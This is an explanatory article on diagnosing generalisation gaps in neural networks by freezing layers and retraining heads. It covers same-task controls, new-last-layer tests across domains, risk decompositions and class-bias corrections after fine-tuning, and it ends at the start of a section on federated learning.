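# Freezing and retraining network layers to find the source of generalisation gaps

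## What is being asked when features and later layers are tested separately?

Freezing and retraining layers is a way to find out which part of a neural network accounts for its poor performance on data unlike its training data. Researchers hold some layers of the trained network fixed, retrain the others, and measure how much of the lost accuracy comes back.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Freezing a layer means keeping its weights unchanged while other layers train. Retraining a layer means training it again on specified data, starting from random weights unless the experimenter says otherwise.

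### Features, head and cut

Because the layers form a chain, an experimenter can cut the chain at any point and write the network f as a composition of two functions:

f(x) = h(g(x))

Here g is everything below the cut. It turns an input x, such as an image, into a list of numbers called the representation, or the features. The head h is everything above the cut, and it turns the features into an output, such as one score for each class. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) cuts at the final linear layer, so its head is a single matrix of weights. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the features are then the last hidden state, and the head is the matrix that converts it into a score for each possible output. The paper uses this cut because both image networks and transformers have such a layer, and it leaves cuts at intermediate layers for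 later work. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) also divides the network into features and a head, but allows the cut at any hidden layer.

A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen features to test what can be read from them. Linear probes date back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares them to thermometers because they take a reading at each layer without altering the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block of layers.

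### Two meanings of the gap

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) gives the usual formal definition, in which ID and OOD tests both use new samples and differ only in the source of those samples. A change of source, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a later year, is a distribution shift.

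"Generalisation gap" has several meanings, so researchers need to specify which one an experiment measures. In textbooks, it often means the difference between performance on the training examples and on fresh examples of the same kind. Under distribution shift, it can also mean the ID–OOD gap or the reference gap. The ID–OOD gap is a single network's accuracy on in-distribution (ID) data minus its accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The reference gap is the difference in accuracy on the same OOD data between a network trained end to end (all layers together) with data from the new distribution and the original network, which never saw such data.

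The ID–OOD gap is easier to measure, but it mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the new data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, gives the example of detecting wheat heads in field photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. A detector could therefore score worse in a new region even if it were trained only on photographs from that region.

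The two measures differ considerably on tissue images in the same collection, where the task is to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue. Networks trained on patches from three hospitals scored 93.2 per cent on other patches from those hospitals and 70.3 per cent on patches from an unseen one, an ID–OOD gap of 22.9 points. *WILDS* then moved one of the unseen hospital's ten slides into the training data and retrained the networks. On the remaining nine slides, these networks scored 82.9 per cent and networks trained without the added slide scored 71.0 per cent, a reference gap of 11.9 points. That figure probably understates the effect of the shift, because one slide provides little training data. It is also noisy, since accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6 to 10 points.

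Sometimes the reference gap is close to zero. The same researchers used New York police records of pedestrian stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences. The researchers concluded that the data for those groups were probably noisier. In such a case, an experimenter has no shortfall to divide between the features and the head, even if the raw difference between groups is large.

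### The experiment and its accounting

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the original data.
2. Choose a cut.
3. Freeze everything below the cut.
4. Retrain everything above the cut on stated data, usually including labelled examples from the new distribution.
5. Test the result on held-out examples from the new distribution, which no training step has used.

To relate the result to the reference gap, the experimenter also needs the accuracy of the original network and of the end-to-end reference on the same held-out examples. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, measured all three. They used image benchmarks divided into domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Their original network was a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned (trained further from pretrained weights) on every domain except one.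 Their reference was the whole network trained with the missing domain included. To test the features, they froze the original network up to its last layer and fitted a new linear classifier on all the domains. They called this access to the missing domain "cheating", because someone facing a new domain would have no labels from it. They split each domain 80 to 20 into training and test examples, so the test images were still not used for training.

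Write A for accuracy on the held-out data from the new distribution. Then:

A(reference) − A(original) = [A(reference) − A(frozen features, new head)] + [A(frozen features, new head) − A(original)]

The left side is the reference gap. The first bracket is the part of the gap that remains after a new head is trained on the new data, and it is attributed to the features. The second bracket is the part that the new head recovers, and it is attributed to the old head.

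For example, if the reference scores 90 per cent, the frozen features with a new head score 86, and the original network scores 70, the reference gap is 20 points. The features account for 90 − 86 = 4 of those points and the head for 86 − 70 = 16.

The middle quantity cancels, so the equation holds whatever number the experiment returns. But a share may not be a sensible measure of how much each part contributes to the gap. The features' share would even be negative when the new head on frozen features outperforms the end-to-end network, as Rosenfeld and colleagues sometimes found. Any harm from the cut itself lowers the middle number and so is counted in the features' share. Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that a linear head gives only a lower bound on what the features could support. In the invented example, a better head might have scored above 86, so at most 4 points can be attributed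 to the features.

The order of the operations also matters. Suppose the experimenter freezes the old head instead, retrains the features beneath it with the new data, and reaches 88 per cent (again an invented figure). The features now account for 18 of the 20 points and the head for 2. Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because the contribution of the features depends on the state of the head, and vice versa. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, found the same dependence on order on a larger scale. They studied image networks that learn features without labels and then receive a linear probe, and they split the total error into four parts, also by adding and subtracting intermediate quantities. Two parts come from the limits of the network's design and of its pretraining method, and the other two from the finite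 data for training the features and the probe. They note that a different path through the intermediate settings would give a different decomposition, and they chose theirs partly because the alternatives would be harder to estimate.

### What the split depends on

The position of the cut alone can determine whether the gap is attributed to the features or to the head. Suppose the new head trains on the same data as the reference. If the cut is at the input, the head is the whole network, so retraining it reproduces the reference and all 20 points are attributed to the head. If the cut is after the last layer, there is nothing left to retrain, so all 20 are attributed to the features. Real experiments cut somewhere in between, so saying that the features are adequate means little without knowing which layer they came from.

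The last layer is usually the one retrained, but *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that classifiers on earlier layers frequently do better under a distribution shift. Information that seems to be missing from the last layer may therefore still be available in earlier ones. On CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, classifiers on earlier layers improved on last-layer retraining by 12 per cent when they had a few labelled examples from the new distribution, and by 7 per cent when they had none.

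The results also depend on the type of head. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on images with partly scrambled labels, then compared three probes on the same layers, scoring them on correctly labelled test images. One probe was quadratic and two were linear. Of the linear probes, one took its weights directly from the geometry of the features, while the other, ordinary logistic regression, learned them by reducing its error on the scrambled labels. In the early layers of ResNet-18, the quadratic probe scored much higher than the geometric one, but in many other layers the geometric probe did better. The geometric probe also mostly beat logistic regression, especially when many labels were wrong. Because two linear heads can give different results, experimenters should report how they fitted the head as well as whether it was linear.

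The amount of retraining data can reverse the ranking of two sets of features. Dubois and colleagues compared two sets of pretrained image features by fitting linear probes to each. The first set reached 76 per cent accuracy and the second 74 with the full ImageNet training set, but with three labelled images per class, the first fell to 37 per cent and the second to 63. Almost any features would look deficient if the new head were trained on fifty examples and compared with a reference trained on fifty thousand.

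At least one apparent contradiction in the literature arises because studies judge features against different standards. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP, a pretrained image model, on ImageNet. ID accuracy rose from 68.33 to 81.47 per cent, while OOD performance declined. Linear probes for the shifted data also lost accuracy as fine-tuning went on, so the paper attributes the decline to distorted features, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues hold that the classifier is the weak point. However, the paper compares fine-tuned features with the same model's features before fine-tuning, while Rosenfeld and colleagues compare features with what an end-to-end network could achieve on the new domain. Features can therefore get worse during fine-tuning and still be good enough to nearly match an end-to-end network.

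### Intervention and correlation

A new linear head on frozen features and a linear probe for the same labels are mathematically the same object, but experimenters use them differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about networks into associations (does A vary with B?), interventions (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would changing A have changed B in this very case?). Evidence of one kind does not support a claim of the next. A probe's accuracy is an association between features and labels, whereas replacing the head is an intervention, because the experimenter changes one component, holds the other fixed, and records the effect on the network's own answers.

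Ketha and Ramaswamy took this step. They copied the weights of their geometric linear probe into the network's last layer and set the biases (constant offsets) to zero. In most of their networks, test accuracy rose to the probe's level without further training. The exception was ResNet-18, where the edit often lowered test accuracy, particularly when few labels were wrong.

The step matters because a probe may read something from the features that the network never uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the probe being trained after the network, with nothing connecting what the probe finds to how the network makes its predictions. He cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who erased grammatical properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations. Erasing a property that a probe could read easily did not always do much damage to the model's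 predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which are then confirmed by intervening on the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, also warns that later layers may ignore what a probe can decode.

Replacing the head measures how much that change alters accuracy for a particular set of features and data, but it doesn't show that the failure began in the old head. The result is also easiest to interpret when the intervention is made after training has finished. Freezing a component partway through training changes the gradients (the signals that steer each weight update) for everything still training. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) gives this caution about its own freezing experiments.

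When a new head succeeds, either the features already held what the new data required and the old head used it badly, or the features held only what almost any transformation of the input would preserve and the new head learned the task from the retraining data. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, a probe on one model's features detected faults with a score of 0.83, while the model's own answers scored 0.37 because it called every episode anomalous. The probe's higher score can't be credited to the model's training, because an untrained network's features, and simple statistics of the raw signal, supported detection just as well.

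When a new head fails, either the features lack the information or they hold it in a form that this kind of head could not extract from this much data. Ketha and Ramaswamy note that even if their own linear probe scores poorly, another linear probe might do better.

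## Does cutting and retraining a network lower its accuracy by itself?

Retraining the layers above a frozen cut can lower accuracy even when the frozen features contain everything those layers need. In the original network, the lower and upper layers trained together and adjusted to each other. New upper layers that start from random weights may not reach an equally good solution, in which case the network loses accuracy even on its original task and data.

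Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured this loss layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, while studying how features change from general to task-specific. Image networks almost always learn the same kind of first layer, which detects edges and patches of colour, whatever pictures they train on. The last layer has one output per class, so it is specific to one task. The change must happen somewhere in between. To find out where, the researchers moved the lower layers of a network trained on one task into a network for another task and measured how much accuracy the second network lost.

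### Four treatments and a control

ImageNet contains about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Yosinski and colleagues divided the classes at random into two sets, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images. A random division keeps the two tasks similar. For example, ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, and each set receives six or seven of them on average. The researchers trained an eight-layer network on each set, similar in design to AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

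They then cut these networks at layer n, for every n from 1 to 7. They copied layers 1 to n into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the result on B. (They also ran everything with A and B swapped.) The copied layers came from either the network trained on B or the one trained on A, and during retraining they either stayed frozen or kept learning with the rest. The table compares these four combinations with a baseline network trained on B in the ordinary way.

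| Source of the copied layers | During retraining on B | Accuracy on B, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on B | Frozen | Equal for cuts at layers 1 and 2; lower at 3 to 6, most of all at 4 and 5; nearly equal again by 6 and 7 |
| Network trained on B | Fine-tuned | About equal at every cut |
| Network trained on A | Frozen | Almost equal at layers 1 and 2; slightly lower at 3; clearly lower at 4 to 7 |
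| Network trained on A | Fine-tuned | Higher by 1.6 points on average |

If the network with frozen layers from A scores below the baseline, the features learned on A may suit B badly, or cutting and retraining may lower accuracy whatever the features are. The network with frozen layers from B helps separate these explanations. It goes through the same cut, random restart and retraining, but its features come from task B, so any loss must come from the procedure. Yosinski and colleagues called this same-task control a "selffer" network.

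### Where the cut does harm

The baseline network's top-ranked label was correct for 62.5 per cent of the validation images. The same-task control matched this accuracy when the cut came at layer 1 or 2. It was less accurate for cuts at layers 3 to 6, but the gap had nearly closed by layers 6 and 7.

Cutting the network at a middle layer lowers accuracy because retraining fails to find a good set of upper layers, even though one exists. The frozen features still hold enough information, since the baseline network reached 62.5 per cent with them and putting its old upper layers back would restore that score exactly. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the failure to fragile co-adaptation, in which neurons in neighbouring layers came to depend on each other in complex ways during the first training run. These dependencies could form only because both sides were changing at once, and retraining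 with one side fixed did not recover them.

They suggest that a cut near the top leaves only one or two layers to learn, which is easy enough, and that the top layers may be less co-adapted. A cut just below the final linear layer should also cause little trouble because, with the usual training loss, fitting one linear layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Experiments that retrain only the last layer are therefore less exposed to this harm than experiments that retrain several layers at once.

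When the copied layers from B were fine-tuned instead of frozen, accuracy stayed close to the baseline at every cut. Restarting the upper layers from random weights therefore did no harm by itself, and the drop came from combining the restart with frozen lower layers. Fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem for a diagnostic experiment, however, because it changes the features that the experiment is meant to test.

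Yosinski and colleagues acknowledge that they had few results per layer. Training one network took about nine and a half days on a graphics processor. They used four random divisions of the classes, which gave eight baseline networks. In their reply to the reviewers, published by the NIPS conference, they promised as many further repetitions as their computers allowed. The dip spans several neighbouring cuts, each with its own random restart, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the exact size of the loss at any one layer is less certain.

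### Subtracting the control

The control splits the loss of the transferred network in two. With every accuracy measured on task B, and with the copied layers frozen in both cases:

A(baseline) − A(layers from A) = [A(baseline) − A(layers from B)] + [A(layers from B) − A(layers from A)]

The gap between the baseline and the same-task control is the accuracy lost to the cut, and the gap between the control and the transferred network is the accuracy lost by using features from another task. In a hypothetical example, the baseline scores 62 per cent, the same-task control 58 and the transferred network 57. The transferred network has lost 5 points, 4 from the cut and 1 from the features.

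In the experiment, lost co-adaptation accounted for most of the drop in accuracy at layers 3, 4 and 5, and task-specific features accounted for most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the researchers would have concluded that features become strongly task-specific from about layer 4, even though much of the drop at the earlier layers was unrelated to the change of task.

The transferred networks had lost about 8 points by the last cut. The loss grew to 25 points when Yosinski and colleagues made the tasks as different as ImageNet allows, with 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 classes of natural things in the other. Features transferred between these sets still did better than frozen random layers. The researchers reported no same-task control for this division, but the control lost almost nothing at layer 7 in the random division, so most of the 25 points probably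 reflect task-specific features.

The same correction applies to the reference gap under distribution shift, with the reference network in place of the baseline. The control is to freeze the reference network's lower layers, reset its upper layers, retrain them on the same data and measure the drop in accuracy. In the earlier invented example, the reference scored 90 per cent and the features accounted for 4 points of the gap. If the reference fell to 87 per cent after being cut and retrained, the procedure would account for 3 of those points and the features for only 1.

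The subtraction assumes that the cut harms both networks equally, which may not be true. For the control, we know that some set of upper layers reaches the full baseline accuracy. For features from elsewhere, we don't know how accurate the best possible upper layers would be, and retraining might fall short of them by more or less than it does in the control. The corrected figure is still a better estimate than the uncorrected one, but it can't be exact. Similarly, transplants between separately trained networks can fail because the layers next to the copied ones never adjusted to them.

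### Why fine-tuned transfer beat the baseline

Networks that took their lower layers from A and were then fine-tuned in full on B were more accurate than networks trained on B alone. The gain averaged 1.6 points over all seven cuts and 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. Yosinski and colleagues averaged over ranges of layers because they had few results at each cut. They were somewhat reassured by the nearly identical results at layers 5, 6 and 7, where each network had started from different random upper weights.

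The transferred networks probably beat the baseline mainly because they had also trained on A's images. They had trained for 450,000 steps on A and another 450,000 on B, but the longer training was not the main cause of their advantage. The fine-tuned same-task networks also trained for 900,000 steps, all of them on B, and the transferred networks still beat them by 1.4 points over all cuts and by 1.7 points with at least five layers kept. Comparing these margins with those over the baseline suggests that the extra steps and the restart added only 0.2 to 0.4 points. In a study of distribution shift, the reference network should therefore train on the old data as well as the new, or it may score too low just because it trained on fewer images.

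A restart sometimes raises accuracy. Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021), in *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeatedly reset part of a network and then retrained the whole network on the same data. On small image datasets this often raised test accuracy, even compared with a baseline allowed the same number of training steps. They also built an artificial task with 256 training examples, in which the label depended on only 3 of 128 input numbers. Resetting just the last layers raised test accuracy on this task from 50.7 to 68.6 per cent, although the networks fitted the training examples perfectly with or without the resets. When data are scarce, a fine-tuned same-task control may therefore score well above the baseline. An experimenter who compares a transferred network only with the baseline could credit the transferred features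 with a gain that the restart would have produced anyway.

### How the loss varies between networks

The loss that Yosinski and colleagues found in AlexNet does not appear in every network. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) repeated the four treatments with small networks that compute the electric potential around a charge in a square box. The networks had four hidden layers, and the two tasks differed only in the position of the charge. The same-task control showed a possible loss only in the narrowest networks, with eight neurons per layer, and mainly for the cut at layer 3. Transfer followed by fine-tuning brought no gain. The origin of the features mattered far more than the cut. With all four layers frozen, the error with features from the other task was roughly 100,000 times that of the control.

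Very early cuts seem to lower accuracy little in newer designs too. In one test in *NoT* (2025), a paper about making a network forget part of its training data, the researchers flipped the sign of every weight in the first layer, froze that layer, reset all the others and retrained. They did this with a plain convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (in which they froze only the step that first converts the image into features). Accuracy was about the same as with training from scratch, which is consistent with the 2014 finding that cuts at layer 1 were harmless.

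Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, wanted to know whether several parties could share control of a model by each holding some of its layers. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then reset a single layer, or a single block of layers in the middle of ResNet-50, and kept the trained weights everywhere else. They ran each experiment three times. When the other layers were frozen, neither network regained its original best error within the number of steps the first training had needed, whichever part was reset. When all layers could learn, both usually regained it in 35 to 45 per cent of those steps.

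With the other layers frozen, ResNet-50 regained 90 per cent of its original improvement over an untrained network, typically in 2 to 15 per cent of the steps it had first taken to reach that level. AlexNet did not regain even 80 per cent in the number of steps it had first needed to reach 80 per cent. In a ResNet, skip connections add a block's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Martic and colleagues suggest that this spreads features across many layers, so the position of the missing layer matters less. Transformers also have skip connections, so AlexNet's losses may not predict theirs well.

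### The loss on corrupted images

Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, ran what amounts to a same-task control on ResNet-20, a small network of the same family. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then froze the first one or two blocks, reset all deeper layers and retrained on CIFAR-10. They tested the resulting networks on ordinary images and on CIFAR-10C, which contains the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images, converted from the average error they reported.

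| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Loss in points | Accuracy on corrupted images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% | – | 68.4% | – |
| One block kept | 91.2% | 0.8 | 67.4% | 1.0 |
| Two blocks kept | 91.5% | 0.5 | 67.1% | 1.3 |

Ruan and colleagues describe accuracy under corruption as dropping by 3 to 4 per cent. That figure matches the relative rise in error, from 31.6 per cent to 32.6 or 32.9. Accuracy fell by 1.0 or 1.3 percentage points. Clean error rose by less in percentage points but by more in relative terms, about 10 per cent with one block kept and 6 per cent with two.

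Accounting for a generalisation gap involves adding and subtracting points, so the difference in points is what matters. Suppose an experimenter freezes two blocks and runs the same-task control on clean images only. The control shows a loss of 0.5 points, but the cut lowers accuracy on corrupted images by 1.3 points, so the experimenter would wrongly attribute the remaining 0.8 points to the features. Keeping two blocks would also look better than keeping one on clean images, though it is worse on corrupted images. The control therefore also needs a test on the shifted data used to measure the gap, because clean accuracy alone can miss part of the harm.

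Ruan and colleagues also explain the loss differently from Yosinski and colleagues. In ordinary training the lower layers keep changing, so the upper layers receive many slightly different versions of each image's features. They think this variety acts like data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and freezing the lower layers removes it. As evidence, they joined lower layers saved at one stage of training to upper layers saved at another. Upper layers from epoch 300 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) still classified over 98 per cent of the training images correctly with lower layers from as early as epoch 150. The upper layers therefore tolerate changes in the lower layers better than the word "fragile" suggests, at least late in training.

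Accuracy on the training images could help decide between these explanations. If retraining has trouble finding a good solution, the cut network should fit its training images worse. If the network only lacks variety, it should fit them as well as before but do worse on new images. Both groups report only held-out accuracy for their cut and retrained networks, so the question remains open.

The ResNet-20 measurements need repeating before anyone relies on differences this small. Ruan and colleagues don't report the number of runs or error bars for this test. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the choice of images alone creates an uncertainty of about 0.3 points at 92 per cent accuracy, and variation between random starts would add more. The reversal between one and two blocks depends on differences of 0.3 points in each direction and could easily be noise. The drop in accuracy from the original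 network is more credible because it appears for both cuts and on both kinds of image. But if all the comparisons use the same original network, and it happened to train unusually well, every retrained version would look worse.

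## On an unfamiliar domain, how much accuracy can a new last layer recover?

Replacing only the last linear layer avoids most of the harm that replacing more layers can do, so it is a relatively clean test of whether a network's features suit new data. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran this test on image collections from DomainBed, a standard benchmark for performance on unseen domains. A new last layer, trained with labelled images from the unseen domain, scored roughly 10 to 15 points higher than the best methods of the time, which had no such images. On most domains it came close to a network trained end to end with access to the same images, and on a few it fell about 5 points short.

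Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that ordinary training may already produce good enough features, and that the main difficulty is finding a last layer that works on a new domain without training on it. Many researchers had assumed that networks fail on new domains because they learn the wrong features, and had designed training objectives that change the whole network.

### One domain in numbers

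*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) includes a similar test on Office-Home, which contains 65 kinds of object in four styles. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on clip art, product pictures and photographs, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on 20 or 80 per cent of the images in the fourth style, Art. They repeated this with a ResNet-50 that had only been pretrained on ImageNet, and with a network made by averaging the weights of 20 fine-tuned networks. The table gives accuracy on Art.

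| Source of the frozen features | Original head, no Art images | New head, 20% of Art | New head, 80% of Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pretraining only | – | 61.2% | 74.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the other three styles | 62.9% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
| Average of 20 fine-tuned networks | 67.3% | 70.4% | 78.1% |

For the single fine-tuned network, a new last layer trained on 80 per cent of the Art images raised accuracy by 11.8 points, within the range Rosenfeld and colleagues reported. Training it on 20 per cent of the images raised accuracy by 5.1 points. The researchers did not train a reference network end to end, so the share of the gap that remained is unknown.

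### What fine-tuning contributed

Rosenfeld and colleagues credited the gain to fine-tuning on the training domains, because the same kind of head, trained on features from before fine-tuning with the same access to the unseen domain, did not reliably do well. They made this comparison because a ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its last layer, and with enough numbers a linear head can fit almost any task, whatever those numbers describe.

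Accuracy usually fell with smaller representations, and the new head's advantage over the original network narrowed when the representation was much smaller. Some of the recoverable accuracy therefore depends on giving the head many features to use.

The Art results fit this explanation less well. With 20 per cent of the images, the fine-tuned features beat the pretrained ones by 6.8 points, but with 80 per cent the lead was only 0.3 points, well within the noise. Given enough labelled Art images, the head could apparently learn the task almost as well from pretrained features as from fine-tuned ones. The experimental design may explain part of the disagreement, since Rosenfeld and colleagues trained one head on all the domains together, while the heads in the Art test were trained on Art alone.

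### Why the result is a lower bound

Rosenfeld and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better head may exist. They trained a single linear head for all domains, using a fixed 3,000 steps and no validation set. The shortfall of about 5 points on a few domains could come from these choices as well as from the features.

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and fitted linear heads to its features using the tissue images from *WILDS*. On one unseen hospital, a head fitted with labels from that hospital classified 87.7 per cent of the patches correctly, while a head trained only on the three original hospitals classified 90.3 per cent correctly. The features could therefore support an accuracy of at least 90.3 per cent on the new hospital, more than the head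 fitted with its labels recovered.

### Finding the head without labels

The new-head test needs labels from the unseen domain, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical method. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proposed Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE) to find a head without those labels. DARE assumes that each domain distorts a common set of features differently.

DARE first transforms the frozen features of each training domain so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out. It then fits one linear head to all the transformed features, with a constraint that keeps each domain's average features from influencing the prediction. For a new domain, it uses the average of the transformations from the training domains. The table compares DARE with an ordinary linear head on the same features. Neither head used any data from the test domain, and each figure is an average over the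 domains in the collection.

| Collection | Ordinary head | DARE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 69.2% | +3.2 |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.9% | +1.0 |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 77.7% | −0.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 42.4% | +2.3 |

These gains are much smaller than the 10 to 15 points available with labels. To see why a single head does poorly across several domains, Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate head to each domain and compared the directions of their weights. On VLCS, the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.20 and 0.44, depending on which domain they held out for testing, so the best head differed a good deal between domains. DARE's transformation raised the similarity to between 0.59 and 0.72 but did not improve average accuracy on VLCS.

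### Four sources of error

The four-part decomposition by Dubois and colleagues separates errors caused by poor features from errors caused by giving the head too few examples. They call the network that computes the features the encoder and the head the probe. Their formulas use five symbols:

- Φ is the set of encoders that the chosen architecture can express.
- F is the set of permitted probes, such as all linear ones.
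- A is the pretraining method, applied to unlimited data.
- U is the finite set of examples for pretraining the encoder.
- S is the finite set of labelled examples for training the probe.

R is the expected error on the task, and its two subscripts give the limits on the encoder and on the probe. R(Φ,F) is the error of the best possible encoder with the best possible probe. R(A,F) is the error when method A has produced the encoder from unlimited data and the probe is still the best possible. In R(A,S) the probe has trained on the finite set S, and in R(U,S), the error of a real system, the encoder's data are finite too. The total is then:

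R(U,S) = R(Φ,F) + [R(A,F) − R(Φ,F)] + [R(A,S) − R(A,F)] + [R(U,S) − R(A,S)]

| Part of the error | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | R(Φ,F) | The architecture cannot perform the task perfectly |
| Representation usability | R(A,F) − R(Φ,F) | The pretraining method does not put the information in a form the probe can use |
| Probe generalisation | R(A,S) − R(A,F) | The probe trains on limited data |
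| Encoder generalisation | R(U,S) − R(A,S) | The encoder pretrains on limited data |

Dubois and colleagues use the ImageNet training set as a substitute for unlimited data, which nobody has. They estimate R(Φ,F) from the training error of an ordinary supervised network with the same architecture, and R(A,F) from the probe's error on its own training images. For R(A,S), they test the probe on images used to pretrain the encoder but not to train the probe. R(U,S) is the usual test error. All four parts can therefore be estimated without pretraining another encoder.

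Across 169 pretrained models, representation usability was once the largest source of error, but it shrank steadily between 2016 and 2019. Probe generalisation is now the largest source. Encoder generalisation error was small, and approximation error was negligible. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of these models themselves and caution that the selection may be biased.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compare against an end-to-end network with the same architecture, which largely cancels the approximation error. An experimenter can also estimate the probe's generalisation error by giving the head more data. On Art, training the head on 80 per cent of the images instead of 20 per cent raised accuracy with the fine-tuned features from 68.0 to 74.7 per cent. The features did not change, so at least 6.7 points of the error with the smaller set came from the head's limited data.

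However, training a new head cannot separate representation usability from encoder generalisation. The frozen features may be inadequate because the training method was unsuitable, the encoder needed more images or, under a distribution shift, its training images came from the wrong domains. Dubois and colleagues' decomposition has no separate term for this last cause, since they drew all their data from ImageNet. It also leaves out the failure of the original head, which Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to measure, because every probe is trained and tested on the same task.

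### When fine-tuning leaves out some classes

Fine-tuning can also reduce a network's accuracy on classes it was trained on earlier. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on all 65 Office-Home classes in one style, then fine-tuned it on 30 of them in another. In the new style, accuracy on those 30 classes rose from 61.8 to 88.3 per cent, but accuracy on the other 35 fell from 65.5 to 22.4 per cent.

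To test the features without the head, they assigned each image to the class whose average features were nearest. They calculated these averages from separate labelled images in the new style, including images of the absent classes. By this measure, fine-tuning had improved the features for the absent classes, raising accuracy on them from 73.7 to 75.8 per cent on Office-Home and from 32.5 to 50.5 per cent on artistic versions and sketches of ImageNet classes.

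They then split the network's predicted probability for an absent class c into two factors:

p(c | x) = p(absent | x) × p(c | x, absent)

The first factor is the probability that image x belongs to any absent class, and the second is the probability of class c given that it does. The network could still distinguish the absent classes from each other, and even got better at this early in fine-tuning. It failed because it gave the fine-tuned classes much higher scores, so it assigned most images from absent classes to fine-tuned ones.

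This suggested a simple repair, adding the same constant γ to the score of every absent class. The table shows accuracy over all classes with the γ that worked best on the test data. The reference is a network fine-tuned on all classes, and VTAB here means eight varied image collections.

| Data | Fine-tuned on some classes | With γ added | Reference | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
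| ImageNet art and sketches | 43.3% | 60.8% | 71.1% | 63% |
| VTAB | 62.8% | 69.3% | 80.6% | 37% |
| Office-Home | 53.5% | 72.7% | 82.1% | 67% |

Correcting with a single constant therefore recovers more than half the gap in two of the three cases. The features may not cause the rest of the gap, because a constant is a far weaker correction than a new head.

Unlike the new-head test, this repair can work without any images of the missing classes. One way to choose γ is to treat some of the fine-tuned classes as if they were absent and find the value that balances accuracy between those classes and the rest. On Office-Home, this method gave 72.2 per cent accuracy, almost as high as with the best γ. On VTAB, it overcorrected and lowered overall accuracy from 62.8 to 57.4 per cent.

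Fine-tuning with a frozen head lowered the nearest-average score for the absent classes on Office-Home from 73.7 to 69.5 per cent. Mai and colleagues suggest that training on only some classes pushes the network to favour them. With the head frozen, the features have to change instead, which may damage the information they hold about the absent classes. The features also improved less when the fine-tuned classes were all alike, such as dogs. Adam and similar optimisers needed more careful settings than plain gradient descent.

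### When several devices train one network on uneven data

In federated learning, several devices or organisations train copies of a network on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages the weights. Accuracy often falls when the classes are unevenly divided among the participants. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) examines whether averaging destroys the features or only leaves the head unable to use them. All the networks compared were tested on the same kind of images, so the gap comes from how the training data were divided rather than from a new domain.

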